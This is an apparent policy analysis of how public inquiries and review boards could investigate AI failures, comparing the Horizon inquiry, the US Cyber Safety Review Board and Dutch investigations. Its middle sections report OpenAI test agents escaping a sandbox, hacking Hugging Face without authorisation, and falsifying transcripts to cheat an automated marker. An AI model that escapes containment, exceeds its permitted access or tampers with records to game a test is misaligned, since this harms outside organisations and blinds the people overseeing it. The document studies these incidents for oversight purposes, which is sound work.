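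But Williams had an advantage that an AI panel might lack. Before his inquiry became statutory, the High Court had ruled that Horizon could create false losses, in a judgment with a technical appendix and a summary of bugs. Cipione used these as background. After that ruling, evidence that someone at Fujitsu had known about the problem was damning. An AI developer might dispute the basic facts and claim, for example, that a hospital had set up the agent badly. A worried message from one of its engineers would then prove little until experts had established what went wrong.

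It is also possible that nobody at the company knew. Horizon drew steady complaints for years, but a new model could cause a disaster within weeks in a way none of its developers expected. The panel would then have to decide whether they should have expected it, a technical judgement that depends on which tests were available at the time and what they would have shown.

An inquiry that exposes bad management may still leave the technical danger in place. If executives ignored a warning, the company can replace them and change its procedures, but its next model might behave the same way. So the argument for inquiries is strongest when people suffered because a company ignored or hid warnings, and much weaker when the failure surprised everyone.

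### Learned weights instead of readable code

Cipione barely looked at Horizon's code, but he benefited from the work of people who had read it. Fujitsu's known error logs had one section for the underlying cause of each fault and another for the evidence staff had checked. Staff did not always fill in every section, but many of the diagnoses already existed when the inquiry began. An AI developer might keep an equally large collection of incident tickets, which an expert could search with similar tools. The tickets might record exactly which files an agent deleted, but the entry for the cause would often be blank or a guess, because nobody can read a large model's weights the way engineers read code.

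Demonstrating a fault would also be different. A Horizon bug followed from the code and the circumstances, so an engineer who recreated the circumstances could expect to see it again. Large models usually generate each word partly at random, so the same instructions can lead to different actions. Suppose experts gave the hospital agent its original task 200 times and it deleted records in three runs. This would show that the agent could cause the harm and roughly how often, but not why it did so on the day of the accident. A single run without deletions would do almost nothing to clear the developer.

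In his evidence, Cipione distinguished two qualities that make a system's results trustworthy. Transparency means anyone can see how the system handled the data, for instance by reading its code. Auditability means the system has recorded the result of every step, so an outsider can check each one. He said either would probably give people some comfort, and both would give more.

An AI agent lacks transparency in this sense, but it can be auditable if the developer has kept complete logs of the instructions it received, the commands it issued and the results. Investigators could compare the developer's log with the hospital's records of the commands that reached its servers. A command that appeared only in the hospital's records would suggest that the log was incomplete.

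An AI inquiry could question witnesses under oath much as the Horizon inquiry did, if it could reach them. Fujitsu's British company supplied and supported Horizon, and it produced tens of thousands of support tickets when the inquiry asked. A developer in California might refuse a similar request. Even the Horizon inquiry did not get every witness it wanted. The Post Office's former general counsel, who had led its case against the postmasters in court, failed to appear, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* (2026).

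The expert's instructions would have to change most in an AI inquiry. Cipione could rely heavily on Fujitsu's records because its engineers had understood many of the faults and had written down the causes for one another, long before the inquiry began and with no thought of impressing it. An AI company's engineers might be just as candid in their tickets and still be wrong about why their model failed. The inquiry would therefore have to ask its expert to test the model as well as read the company's files.

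## OpenAI's review of its own agents, and what outsiders would need to repeat it

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of training and testing records to find out what else its agents had done on other people's computers. The company estimated that one person would need around 66 million years to read that much plain text. The Horizon inquiry's expert, by comparison, had 56,489 error tickets to search. OpenAI knew its own systems, employed the engineers who had built them and could pay for the computing, so its search gives a fair idea of the technical capacity an inquiry would need.

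### The Hugging Face incident

The search followed an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July the company announced that an AI agent system had broken into its servers. Its staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

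Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own. It had been measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off, in a test environment designed to keep them away from the internet. The agents got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes how the company made the connection. On 19 July a monitoring tool detected unusual activity on OpenAI's network. The next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had collected. Hugging Face replied that, during its own investigation, it had already replaced two of these credentials and had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

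OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In May an internal team saw one agent using an improvised message board and others going online without permission. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. An inquiry could investigate that decision as the Horizon inquiry investigated Fujitsu's managers, but it would need more than OpenAI's published report. Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the report quotes essentially none of the employees' reasoning and none of the models'.

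OpenAI also let three outside researchers examine some of the evidence. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They quoted the agents' reasoning at length in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, which involved three organisations. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement and found evidence that its models had breached real systems during testing. Without that announcement, Anthropic might never have found these incidents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that he was "not really sure" why any leading AI company would not monitor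 its agents' logs constantly.

### The search of OpenAI's records

OpenAI has been working back through its records a month at a time. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* describes a broad search, followed by three rounds of review by AI models, after which human investigators look at each remaining case. The company uses about 7,000 advanced AI chips for this, at a cost of over half a million US dollars a day, or more than $15 million a month, not including the investigators' pay.

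By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It sent a notice whenever a model had bypassed an organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its services, and it leaned towards notifying in doubtful cases. Some agents had used exposed passwords while others had only posted spam, so the figure is not a count of hacked organisations. A month into the search, the company had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, but it expected to send more notices.

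These results depend on OpenAI's own search and criteria. An inquiry could check them without repeating the whole exercise. Its experts could run the search on a month that contained a known incident, such as the Medicare one, and see whether the AI reviewers flagged it. They could also read a random sample of the records the reviewers rejected, but this would probably miss rare incidents. If one run in a million contained a serious incident, a sample of 10,000 runs would have only about a 1% chance of including one.

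Outsiders have found one episode without access to OpenAI's records. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a wiki for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). The day after they published, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed this. Eleven days later it disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). The wiki kept a public history of every edit, but few of the organisations whose systems an agent might enter do the same.

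### How investigators reconstruct an AI incident

Investigators should start with the evidence that will disappear soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, put the evidence in order, from the shortest-lived to the longest-lived:

1. The contents of the chips running the model, which the next request may overwrite.
2. The full text the model received, including its standing instructions and any documents the system looked up for it.
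3. Messages and commands on their way between the model and other software.
4. The working memory of the computers that run the agent.
5. Logs of requests and responses.
6. The collection of documents the system consults, which may keep changing.
7. Stored records of the agent's actions, and anything it has saved for later tasks.
8. The model weights.
9. The training data and the history of how the developer built the model.

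An inquiry that starts weeks after the event will find little of the first four items unless the company was already recording them. Weights and training data can last for years and are often the best evidence of why a model misbehaved, but they usually stay with the developer.

Stopping an attack can also destroy evidence. On 20 July OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, reinstalled the software on compromised machines and began rebuilding the affected systems. They had good reason to hurry because agents had gained control of part of the company's network. A later investigator would want to know what evidence the staff had copied before making these changes.

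Investigators would next need to recover the agent's instructions, the commands it sent to other software and the results it received. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also calls for giving them documentation of the system and information about its tools. The paper notes that public databases of AI incidents usually lack sensitive material, such as a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting.

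Investigators must then identify the exact model and the conditions in which it ran, which a version number alone does not show. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, was already available to the public, but the copies in the test ran with fewer safeguards, so an expert who tested the public version would be testing a different system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose that developers create a verifiable, timestamped record that links each action to the version, settings and documents in use at the time. Without such a record, an outsider has to trust the developer to supply the right model.

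Investigators with the right model can rerun the task repeatedly, but the model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that, for this reason, even full access to weights and training logs does not restore effective oversight. The Hugging Face attack would be especially hard to repeat because about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages. Running one agent alone would leave out the others' influence, and running hundreds together would require a much more secure test environment than the one they escaped.

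Finally, investigators have to compare possible causes. Ezell and colleagues divide these into system factors, which come from how the developer built the agent, contextual factors, which come from its task and surroundings, and cognitive errors, which are mistakes in how the agent interpreted information or chose what to do. All three appear in the Hugging Face case:

- OpenAI had trained the main model to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents. This is a system factor.
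- Many of the test's tasks had no permitted solution, about 30–40% by its creators' estimate, and the agents could reach one another through a shared software store. These are contextual factors.
- The agents wrongly assumed that an automated marker would read the records of their work to check for cheating, and some therefore tried to falsify those records. This is a cognitive error.

Investigators could help separate these causes by experiment, giving the same model only solvable tasks or giving the impossible tasks to a less persistent model. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the main model's special training cannot be the whole explanation. Investigators would need to know how many copies of each model OpenAI had launched to tell which model was more likely to join in.

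Dehghantanha and Homayoun's own list of causes is less useful here because it mainly covers attacks by outsiders, such as tampering with training data or hiding instructions in a document. Only one category covers models that misbehave without an attacker.

### One incident at three levels of access

How far an investigator can get through these steps depends on access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented case in which a financial advice firm uses another company's AI assistant. Over several weeks, the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes an unauthorised transaction. Three parties then investigate.

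| Investigator | What it can examine | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The company that supplied the model (white-box access) | The weights, training data and training settings, as well as operating records | With high confidence, that tampered training examples led the assistant to recommend the product |
| The advice firm (grey-box access) | Logs, instructions, stored documents and records of the assistant's actions, but not the inside of the model | With medium confidence, that a suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the firm's policy checks ran as configured |
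| A regulator (black-box access) | The assistant's outputs and whatever the other two hand over | With low confidence, that the harmful behaviour was systematic, but not whether it came from the model or from the material it received |

The supplier has also updated the model by the time the regulator asks, so the regulator can test only a substitute.

A public inquiry would usually start in the same position as the regulator. If it could compel evidence from the advice firm but not from a foreign supplier, it might find no fault with the firm's own controls and still be unable to say what had gone wrong.

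Dehghantanha and Homayoun invented the supplier's case, which partly explains its neat result. No one has yet tested their framework on a set of real investigations. They also warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate in large models and difficult for others to reproduce. If a developer claimed to have found the cause this way, an inquiry's experts would probably ask for the data and repeat the analysis.

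The Hugging Face attack shows how greater access can change the explanation of a failure. In a letter to OpenAI on 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) described the intrusion as an attempt to steal an answer key. Hugging Face's records of what the agents did on its servers could support that reading. But Wijk and colleagues later read the agents' reasoning and concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the test was marked. Many had already found a way to produce the answers but expected to fail because they had got them improperly. The letter was right that the agents wanted to cheat, but hiding the answers better would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

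### Six days inside OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues had roughly what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call grey-box access. OpenAI planned a two-day visit to its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They received about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

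The selection of documents mattered a great deal. OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For their last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The researchers substantially revised their report as they received more data, so a panel that relied only on the first batch would have published a weaker account.

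To check whether the company had left anything out, they also picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. An inquiry's experts could do the same at a developer's office if they had a second set of records to compare with the first.

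Most transcripts were missing some activity, however, and the researchers put their overall coverage at a bit over 90%. In September, Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the logs. This seems to be partly because the agents' test computers sometimes reset themselves and lost recent records. Nothing in the researchers' account suggests that OpenAI removed the missing parts. But some transcripts also appeared to stop early for no known reason, and an inquiry should ask why.

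The agents had altered at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, so that the record of a command or its result was false in places. All the examples the researchers found were small, obvious tests, apparently preparations for deceiving the automated marker. The researchers looked for subtler changes and found none, but could not rule them out. Such tampering is another reason to compare a developer's logs with the victim's records.

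The researchers had far more material than they could read, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. An inquiry would probably also have to use AI to read the evidence. It would be wise to use models from more than one developer and have people check a random sample of their work.

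The agents' chains of thought were very informative because many agents wrote openly that they were cheating. Agents in future investigations may be less open. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising a model for thinking about cheating led it to hide its intentions. Even a candid chain of thought is only text the model produced before acting, and it may omit whatever in the model's training made the action likely. If an agent wrote that it deleted files "to save space", investigators could test that explanation by giving it plenty of space and checking whether it still deleted them.

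Wijk and colleagues could not run such a test on the main model because OpenAI had already shut it down. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to the model either. The shutdown was a reasonable precaution, but it left the outsiders with only records of the model's behaviour.

The agreed scope excluded the subjects on which a public inquiry would most want independent evidence. METR had publicly called for independent investigations of the root causes of such incidents, as The Decoder reported, and had set out what they should cover. But the researchers did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They also could not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the attack.

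### Lost logs, retired models and trade secrets

Every step so far assumes that someone kept the records. In November 2025 OpenAI reorganised part of the service through which businesses use its models, and a misconfigured setting caused it to lose some audit logs, which record activity on customers' accounts. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring that might have caught the problem. According to OpenAI's account of the root cause, the company discovered the problem in February 2026 only because customers complained. If an agent had caused a disaster during those three months, some of the evidence might have been missing even if nobody had tried to hide it.

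Companies have said more about preserving models than about preserving logs. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep, for as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it had released to the public and of later models in significant internal use. An experimental model that a few researchers tested for a month might not qualify, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Within days of discovering the attack, OpenAI locked down that model's weights by moving them into restricted storage and removing the available copies from their original locations. This was mainly a security measure, but it should also have preserved the most durable evidence.

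An old model's weights are of little use without the software, instructions and tools it ran with. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, includes initial guidelines on investigating misalignment incidents. The most useful commitments for an inquiry would be to keep the complete records of every training and test run for a fixed minimum period, and to suspend deletion as soon as anyone suspects an incident. The minimum period would protect evidence of incidents that nobody has noticed yet, but it would be expensive, since the records OpenAI is now searching already fill 50 petabytes. Some logs also contain personal information that a company should not keep for longer than necessary.

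Even if the evidence survives, the company may resist sharing it. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI removed some details about the main model's training and use from the outside researchers' report. Those details could help explain why the model behaved as it did. A British panel could read such material in private, but it would have to explain its conclusions to the public without revealing it.

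Legal privilege may be a bigger obstacle. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to help investigate the attack, and OpenAI's technical report describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts retained to assist its lawyers. Companies often arrange investigations this way, which may let them argue that the experts' work is confidential legal material. If a British inquiry accepted that argument, it could still demand the underlying logs, but its own experts would have to repeat the analysis.

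### Borrowing experts from the government

A British inquiry short of experts would probably look first to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. Developers take its results seriously. Notebookcheck, the website that published Zahn's article, linked OpenAI's delay of its GPT-6.1 Astra model to a simulation by the institute.

The institute's staff already know how to give a model tools, set it a task and measure how often it does something dangerous. As assessors to a panel, they could rerun an incident, judge whether the developer's own tests had been adequate and tell the chair which records to request.

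But investigating an old incident is a different job from testing a new model before release, when testers choose the task and can repeat it if something goes wrong. Investigators have to work from incomplete records and document who handled each file so that a hostile lawyer cannot discredit it. The institute could learn to do this, or it could work alongside police digital forensics specialists.

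The institute's independence would also need scrutiny. If it had tested the hospital agent before release and missed the danger, its staff would be witnesses and could hardly advise the panel on whether the tests were good enough. The institute also relies largely on developers' voluntary cooperation for early access to models, so its managers might worry that helping an inquiry criticise one company would make the others less willing to share theirs. A chair could reduce these problems by borrowing individual experts who had not worked on the model and making them answerable to the inquiry until it reported.

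Computing power is another constraint. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's services in six days, which OpenAI provided for free. An inquiry should not have to depend on the company it is investigating for computing power. It could ask ministers for a computing budget, but a search as large as OpenAI's would cost about $400,000 every day.

### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both began to give outside evaluators more permanent positions inside the company, with access similar to that of its staff. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR employees such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

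OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how they will evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. They can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The agreements also have procedures for disputes and conflicts of interest.

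An assessor who is already at the company when a failure happens has a large advantage over an inquiry that starts months later. The assessor would know how the company stores its records, which engineers to ask and perhaps what the model was like before the failure. If the scope of the assessment allowed it, the assessor could also copy logs in the first few hours.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the way regulators station examiners inside large banks. The comparison is helpful for understanding daily access, but a bank examiner works for a government agency with legal powers, and the bank cannot make the examiner leave. METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them. An assessor who wants the arrangement to continue has some reason to choose questions that the company will accept.

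The Hugging Face investigation gives some evidence on how much this matters. OpenAI decided which dates the researchers would cover, added a question, could remove non-public information and commented on the tone of a draft. But the researchers took no payment and published findings embarrassing to OpenAI. They stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Judging by the report, they answered their seven questions independently but had much less freedom to choose which questions to ask.

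A public inquiry could make up for some of this. It could start from an assessor's published findings and use its own powers to investigate the subjects the company had excluded. The chair could also ask to see the unredacted version. If the assessors had signed confidentiality agreements, the inquiry could call those in Britain as witnesses and require them to answer. These might include staff of Apollo Research, which was founded in London.

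Such a witness might have no documents to hand over, because the assessors work on OpenAI's premises and the files stay there. But they could tell the panel which logs existed, what the model did in their tests and whether the company refused to show them anything. They could also say whether they warned the company before the failure. If they did, they should not also serve as an adviser to the panel.

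## The US Cyber Safety Review Board, an expert panel without power to compel

From 2022 to 2025, the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board brought together senior officials and industry experts to investigate major hacks. It could not force anyone to answer its questions, so, like the assessors inside AI companies, it depended on the cooperation of the companies it examined. Even so, it found that Microsoft could have prevented Chinese hackers from reading the email of senior American officials.

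### How the Board worked

President Biden ordered the Board's creation in May 2021, in Executive Order 14028. The Department of Homeland Security announced its 15 members in February 2022, according to Burr & Forman's *Creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022). Robert Silvers, an under secretary at the department, chaired the Board, and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, was his deputy. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) managed and paid for the Board.

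The Board had no subpoena power because it was created by executive order rather than by an act of Congress. It relied on voluntary cooperation, according to CISA's questions and answers, *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). Members from industry became temporary government employees, disclosed their finances and served in a personal capacity. They had to withdraw from any review where they had a potential conflict of interest, such as one that examined their employer's products or a competitor's. Four members withdrew from the Microsoft review, leaving twelve.

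The Board could not choose its own cases. The president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director assigned them. However, incidents serious enough for the government to form a special coordination group were meant to trigger a review automatically. Members then gathered evidence through private briefings and written answers, and published a report with recommendations.

The Board's first review covered a flaw in Log4j, software that many other programs use. The second covered Lapsus$, a group of hackers who extorted money from companies. About 100 organisations helped with the two reviews. In November 2023, as the Board had recommended, the US communications regulator adopted rules against one of the group's methods, taking over victims' phone numbers.

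### The stolen key

In May and June 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group affiliated with the Chinese government, broke into the email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

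When someone logs in to a Microsoft email account, Microsoft issues a token that proves who the user is and signs it with a secret key. The hackers had somehow obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so they could forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let the hackers use the forged tokens to open government and business mailboxes too.

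The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June and told Microsoft the next day. The department had paid extra for a log of who opened its mailboxes and had written its own alerts to search that log, which few other victims could have done.

The Board's review took just over seven months, far less than a typical British inquiry. The homeland security secretary announced it on 11 August 2023, and the report is dated 20 March 2024. Microsoft gave extensive briefings and written answers, and the Board's leaders believed Microsoft had answered everything "to the best of its ability". The Board also spoke to Amazon, Google and Oracle, which compete with Microsoft in cloud computing, and to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

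### Why the Board called the intrusion preventable

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. It had automated key replacement for business accounts but still replaced consumer keys by hand, and it stopped doing so altogether in 2021 after the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage. It also had no system to alert staff when a key was too old, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

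The Board then compared Microsoft with other cloud companies and found that those companies had security controls that could have blocked or detected this kind of attack. This comparison was probably the best use of the Board's expertise, because it showed that Microsoft could reasonably have done more, even though nobody knew how the hackers had obtained the key.

An expert panel could take the same approach to an AI failure that surprised its developer. If an agent escaped from a test environment, the panel could ask whether other developers' test environments would have contained it.

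The Board also called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and in need of an overhaul, and said the company had given too little priority to security investment and risk management. It wanted the chief executive and directors to publish a reform plan with specific deadlines, and to consider putting security ahead of new features until security had improved substantially.

### How the hackers got the key

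Microsoft's investigators drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, including an insider and a quantum computer that could break encryption. On 6 September 2023 the company said in a blog post that the most probable explanation was that a program had crashed in 2021, the key had ended up in a crash dump (a saved snapshot of the program's memory), and the hackers had reached the dump through an engineer's account.

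Microsoft soon realised that it had not found any crash dump containing the key. It told the Board this in November but did not correct the blog post, and maintained that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft had found the cause would misjudge the remaining risk. After repeated questions from the Board, Microsoft corrected the post on 12 March 2024, eight days before the date on the report. It still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

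A subpoena would probably not have revealed how or when the theft happened, since Microsoft did not have the logs that might have shown this. It might have explained the delay in correcting the blog post. When the Board asked about the delay in writing, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would reveal confidential legal advice. A subpoena cannot normally override legal privilege, but it could have forced Microsoft to hand over ordinary messages between engineers and managers.

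The same gap affects the Board's criticism of management. The Board wrote that Microsoft had decided to stop replacing keys, but did not identify who made the decision or what warnings they had received. The Horizon inquiry could pursue such questions because it could demand documents and examine witnesses in public. Many of the report's footnotes give the source only as "Anonymized", so readers cannot tell who supplied the information. Confidentiality may have made people more candid, but it also makes the findings harder to check.

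Government investigators outside the Board also had trouble. CISA tried to recreate the attack, but without the stolen key it could not forge a token, so it could test only the later steps. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices because Microsoft's initial advice had led it to suspect, wrongly, that the hackers were stealing tokens from them. The British victims also lacked the premium logs, which made it harder for the centre to verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity.

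The Board recommended that cloud companies give customers these logs for free and keep them for at least six months by default. A similar rule for AI agents would help a British inquiry considerably, because a hospital that rented an agent would have its own record of what the agent did and would not need to request one from a company in California.

### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft made its urgent repairs before the review began. Between 24 June and 3 July 2023 it disabled the stolen key, fixed the flaw that let the key open business accounts, replaced other signing keys and improved its monitoring. The change most clearly due to the Board is Microsoft's correction of its blog post.

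The company also launched a wider programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, described "significant effort by Microsoft" to replace outdated technology and improve basic security. Rob Joyce had served on the Board, so he had no obvious reason to flatter the company. But Microsoft announced the initiative in November 2023, months before the report, and embarrassment over the hack might have been enough to prompt it. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian hackers had got into some of its corporate email accounts, and the Board took this as a sign that the weaknesses persisted.

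### Subpoenas, conflicts of interest and the choice of cases

Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told senators in January 2024 that a subpoena would be "a basic and useful mechanism" where companies had profits to protect. Another witness at the hearing disagreed, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Biden administration supported a limited subpoena power, for information the Board could not get voluntarily. Only the Board's federal members would have voted on its use, so members from industry could not have voted to subpoena a competitor.

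Opponents of a subpoena power can argue that companies talk more freely when they aren't forced to. The Microsoft review gives this some support, since the company admitted its mistake to the Board months before it told the public. But Microsoft also had strong commercial reasons to cooperate. The federal government is a very large customer, and the panel included the Pentagon's chief information officer and the official responsible for information security across the government. An AI company that sold little to the government would have less reason to cooperate.

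Critics also worried about members who worked for competing firms. Adkins of Google did not take part in the Microsoft review, and Dmitri Alperovitch, who chaired a think tank, was deputy chair instead. The other three members from outside government came from a bank, the telecoms company Verizon and a nonprofit. The rule on conflicts therefore seems to have worked, although it kept a quarter of the Board's members out of the review. An AI panel would lose more, because experts from Anthropic, Google and Meta would all have to withdraw from an investigation of OpenAI.

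Officials have conflicts of interest as well. CISA had helped the State Department respond to the intrusion, and a senior CISA official, Eric Goldstein, sat on the panel. The Board was therefore better placed to judge Microsoft than to judge the government's own response.

Members also did this work alongside other jobs. In Lawfare, people who had helped design the Board suggested giving its support staff steady work between reviews. They based this on the National Transportation Safety Board, the American body that investigates plane crashes, whose staff track recommendations and study accident trends between investigations.

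The same article called the guidance on which incidents to review "insufficient". Biden's order had directed the Board to begin with the SolarWinds hack, a Russian espionage campaign that reached several federal agencies. The White House and the department assigned it Log4j instead, saying this was more urgent. They may have been right, since attackers were still exploiting the flaw almost two years later. But a government that chooses every case can also prevent the panel from reviewing an awkward one.

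The government could also end a review. In January 2025, at the start of President Trump's second term, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board. The Board was then reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and never reported on it. No statute protected the members or their work. A British minister can also end a statutory inquiry early, but section 14 of the 2005 Act requires the minister to consult the chair and give parliament the reasons.

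### Proposals for an AI version

In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The new board would address several of the old Board's weaknesses by having a basis in statute, the power to subpoena witnesses, and its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. The president would appoint five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate approval, with no more than three from one party. Like the old Board, it would not assign legal fault.

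Markey's board would also be in the same country as OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could subpoena people and records that a British chair could not. A British inquiry could then use whatever the board published. But the board's main job would be to investigate hacks by AI agents that affect US federal information systems or critical infrastructure. The Medicare breach involved an Australian government website, so it might fall outside that remit. The bill also covers near misses, in which someone narrowly averts a hack, so the board might be able to examine an agent that escaped but did no damage.

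The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Mark Warner, would create a different kind of board, one that develops tests and good practice rather than investigating accidents. This Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would include officials and outside experts, some from AI companies. Members would have to publicly disclose their financial and employment ties and withdraw from decisions that would benefit them or their employers.

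Another part of Warner's bill might be more useful to an investigator. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. If the agency kept a copy, investigators could later test the version involved in a failure. The rule would not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack or the one that entered the Medicare portal, because OpenAI did not intend to release either.

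A bipartisan bill to create a cyber and AI review board followed in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series*). The idea has some support in both parties, but any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026). *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 2 December that House Democrats have signalled they will investigate AI companies, while Republicans complain that the government is not enforcing existing laws. Congressional committees already have subpoena power, so they need not wait for a new board. A bill to create one would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. If Markey's version became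 law before 2029, Trump would choose the new board's first members, less than four years after his administration dismissed the previous board's members.

### The Dutch investigation of Citrix

The Dutch Safety Board, which has the legal powers the American panel lacked, has also investigated flaws in an American company's software. On 17 December 2019 Citrix, whose products give staff remote access to their employers' systems, announced that it had found vulnerabilities and offered temporary fixes. Many organisations were attacked before they could act, according to HSD Foundation's *Fundamental Intervention Necessary for Dutch Digital Safety* (2021).

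The Dutch Safety Board examined how everyone involved had dealt with the risks of the flawed software, as well as similar attacks through other products, according to *Reactie OvV onderzoek Citrix* (2022), a letter from the employers' organisation VNO-NCW. The Board's chairman, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, concluded that the Netherlands had no national system for warning all potential victims in time. The Board's *Fundamental intervention is needed to ensure Dutch digital safety and security* also called for larger companies to be legally accountable for how they manage digital security.

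Dijsselbloem's conclusion was about Dutch organisations, and the Board could get evidence about them in the Netherlands. Even if the developer refused to help, an investigation of the hospital agent could likewise establish why managers gave it access to patient records and whether anyone warned them of the danger.

The Dutch investigation was also slower than the American one. Its report came out on 16 December 2021, almost two years after Citrix's announcement, though it covered more incidents and many more organisations than the Microsoft review. Six months later, the government was still preparing its reply and had asked to postpone it (*Brief inzake het verzoek tot uitstel van de reactie op het rapport*, 2022).

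The Board also contacted BSA (2022), which represents the global business software industry. BSA replied that it supported the investigation's overall aim, but Citrix was not a member, so BSA's reply did not commit Citrix to changing anything.

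## Air and road accident investigation

People who think a one-off inquiry would be too slow or lack the expertise to investigate an AI failure often propose a permanent accident investigator instead. The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that must investigate every civil aviation accident in the country and also investigates selected road, rail, pipeline and marine accidents. After a plane crash, the NTSB can start work without a minister having to decide whether to hold an investigation or find someone to run it.

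According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the agency had 416 employees at the end of September 2025 and a yearly budget of about $145 million. Its staff include engineers, chemists, metallurgists and specialists in human performance, and they are on call at all hours. The president nominates the five board members and the Senate confirms them. The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends ways to prevent another, but it cannot regulate or punish anyone.

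### Wreckage, data and the party system

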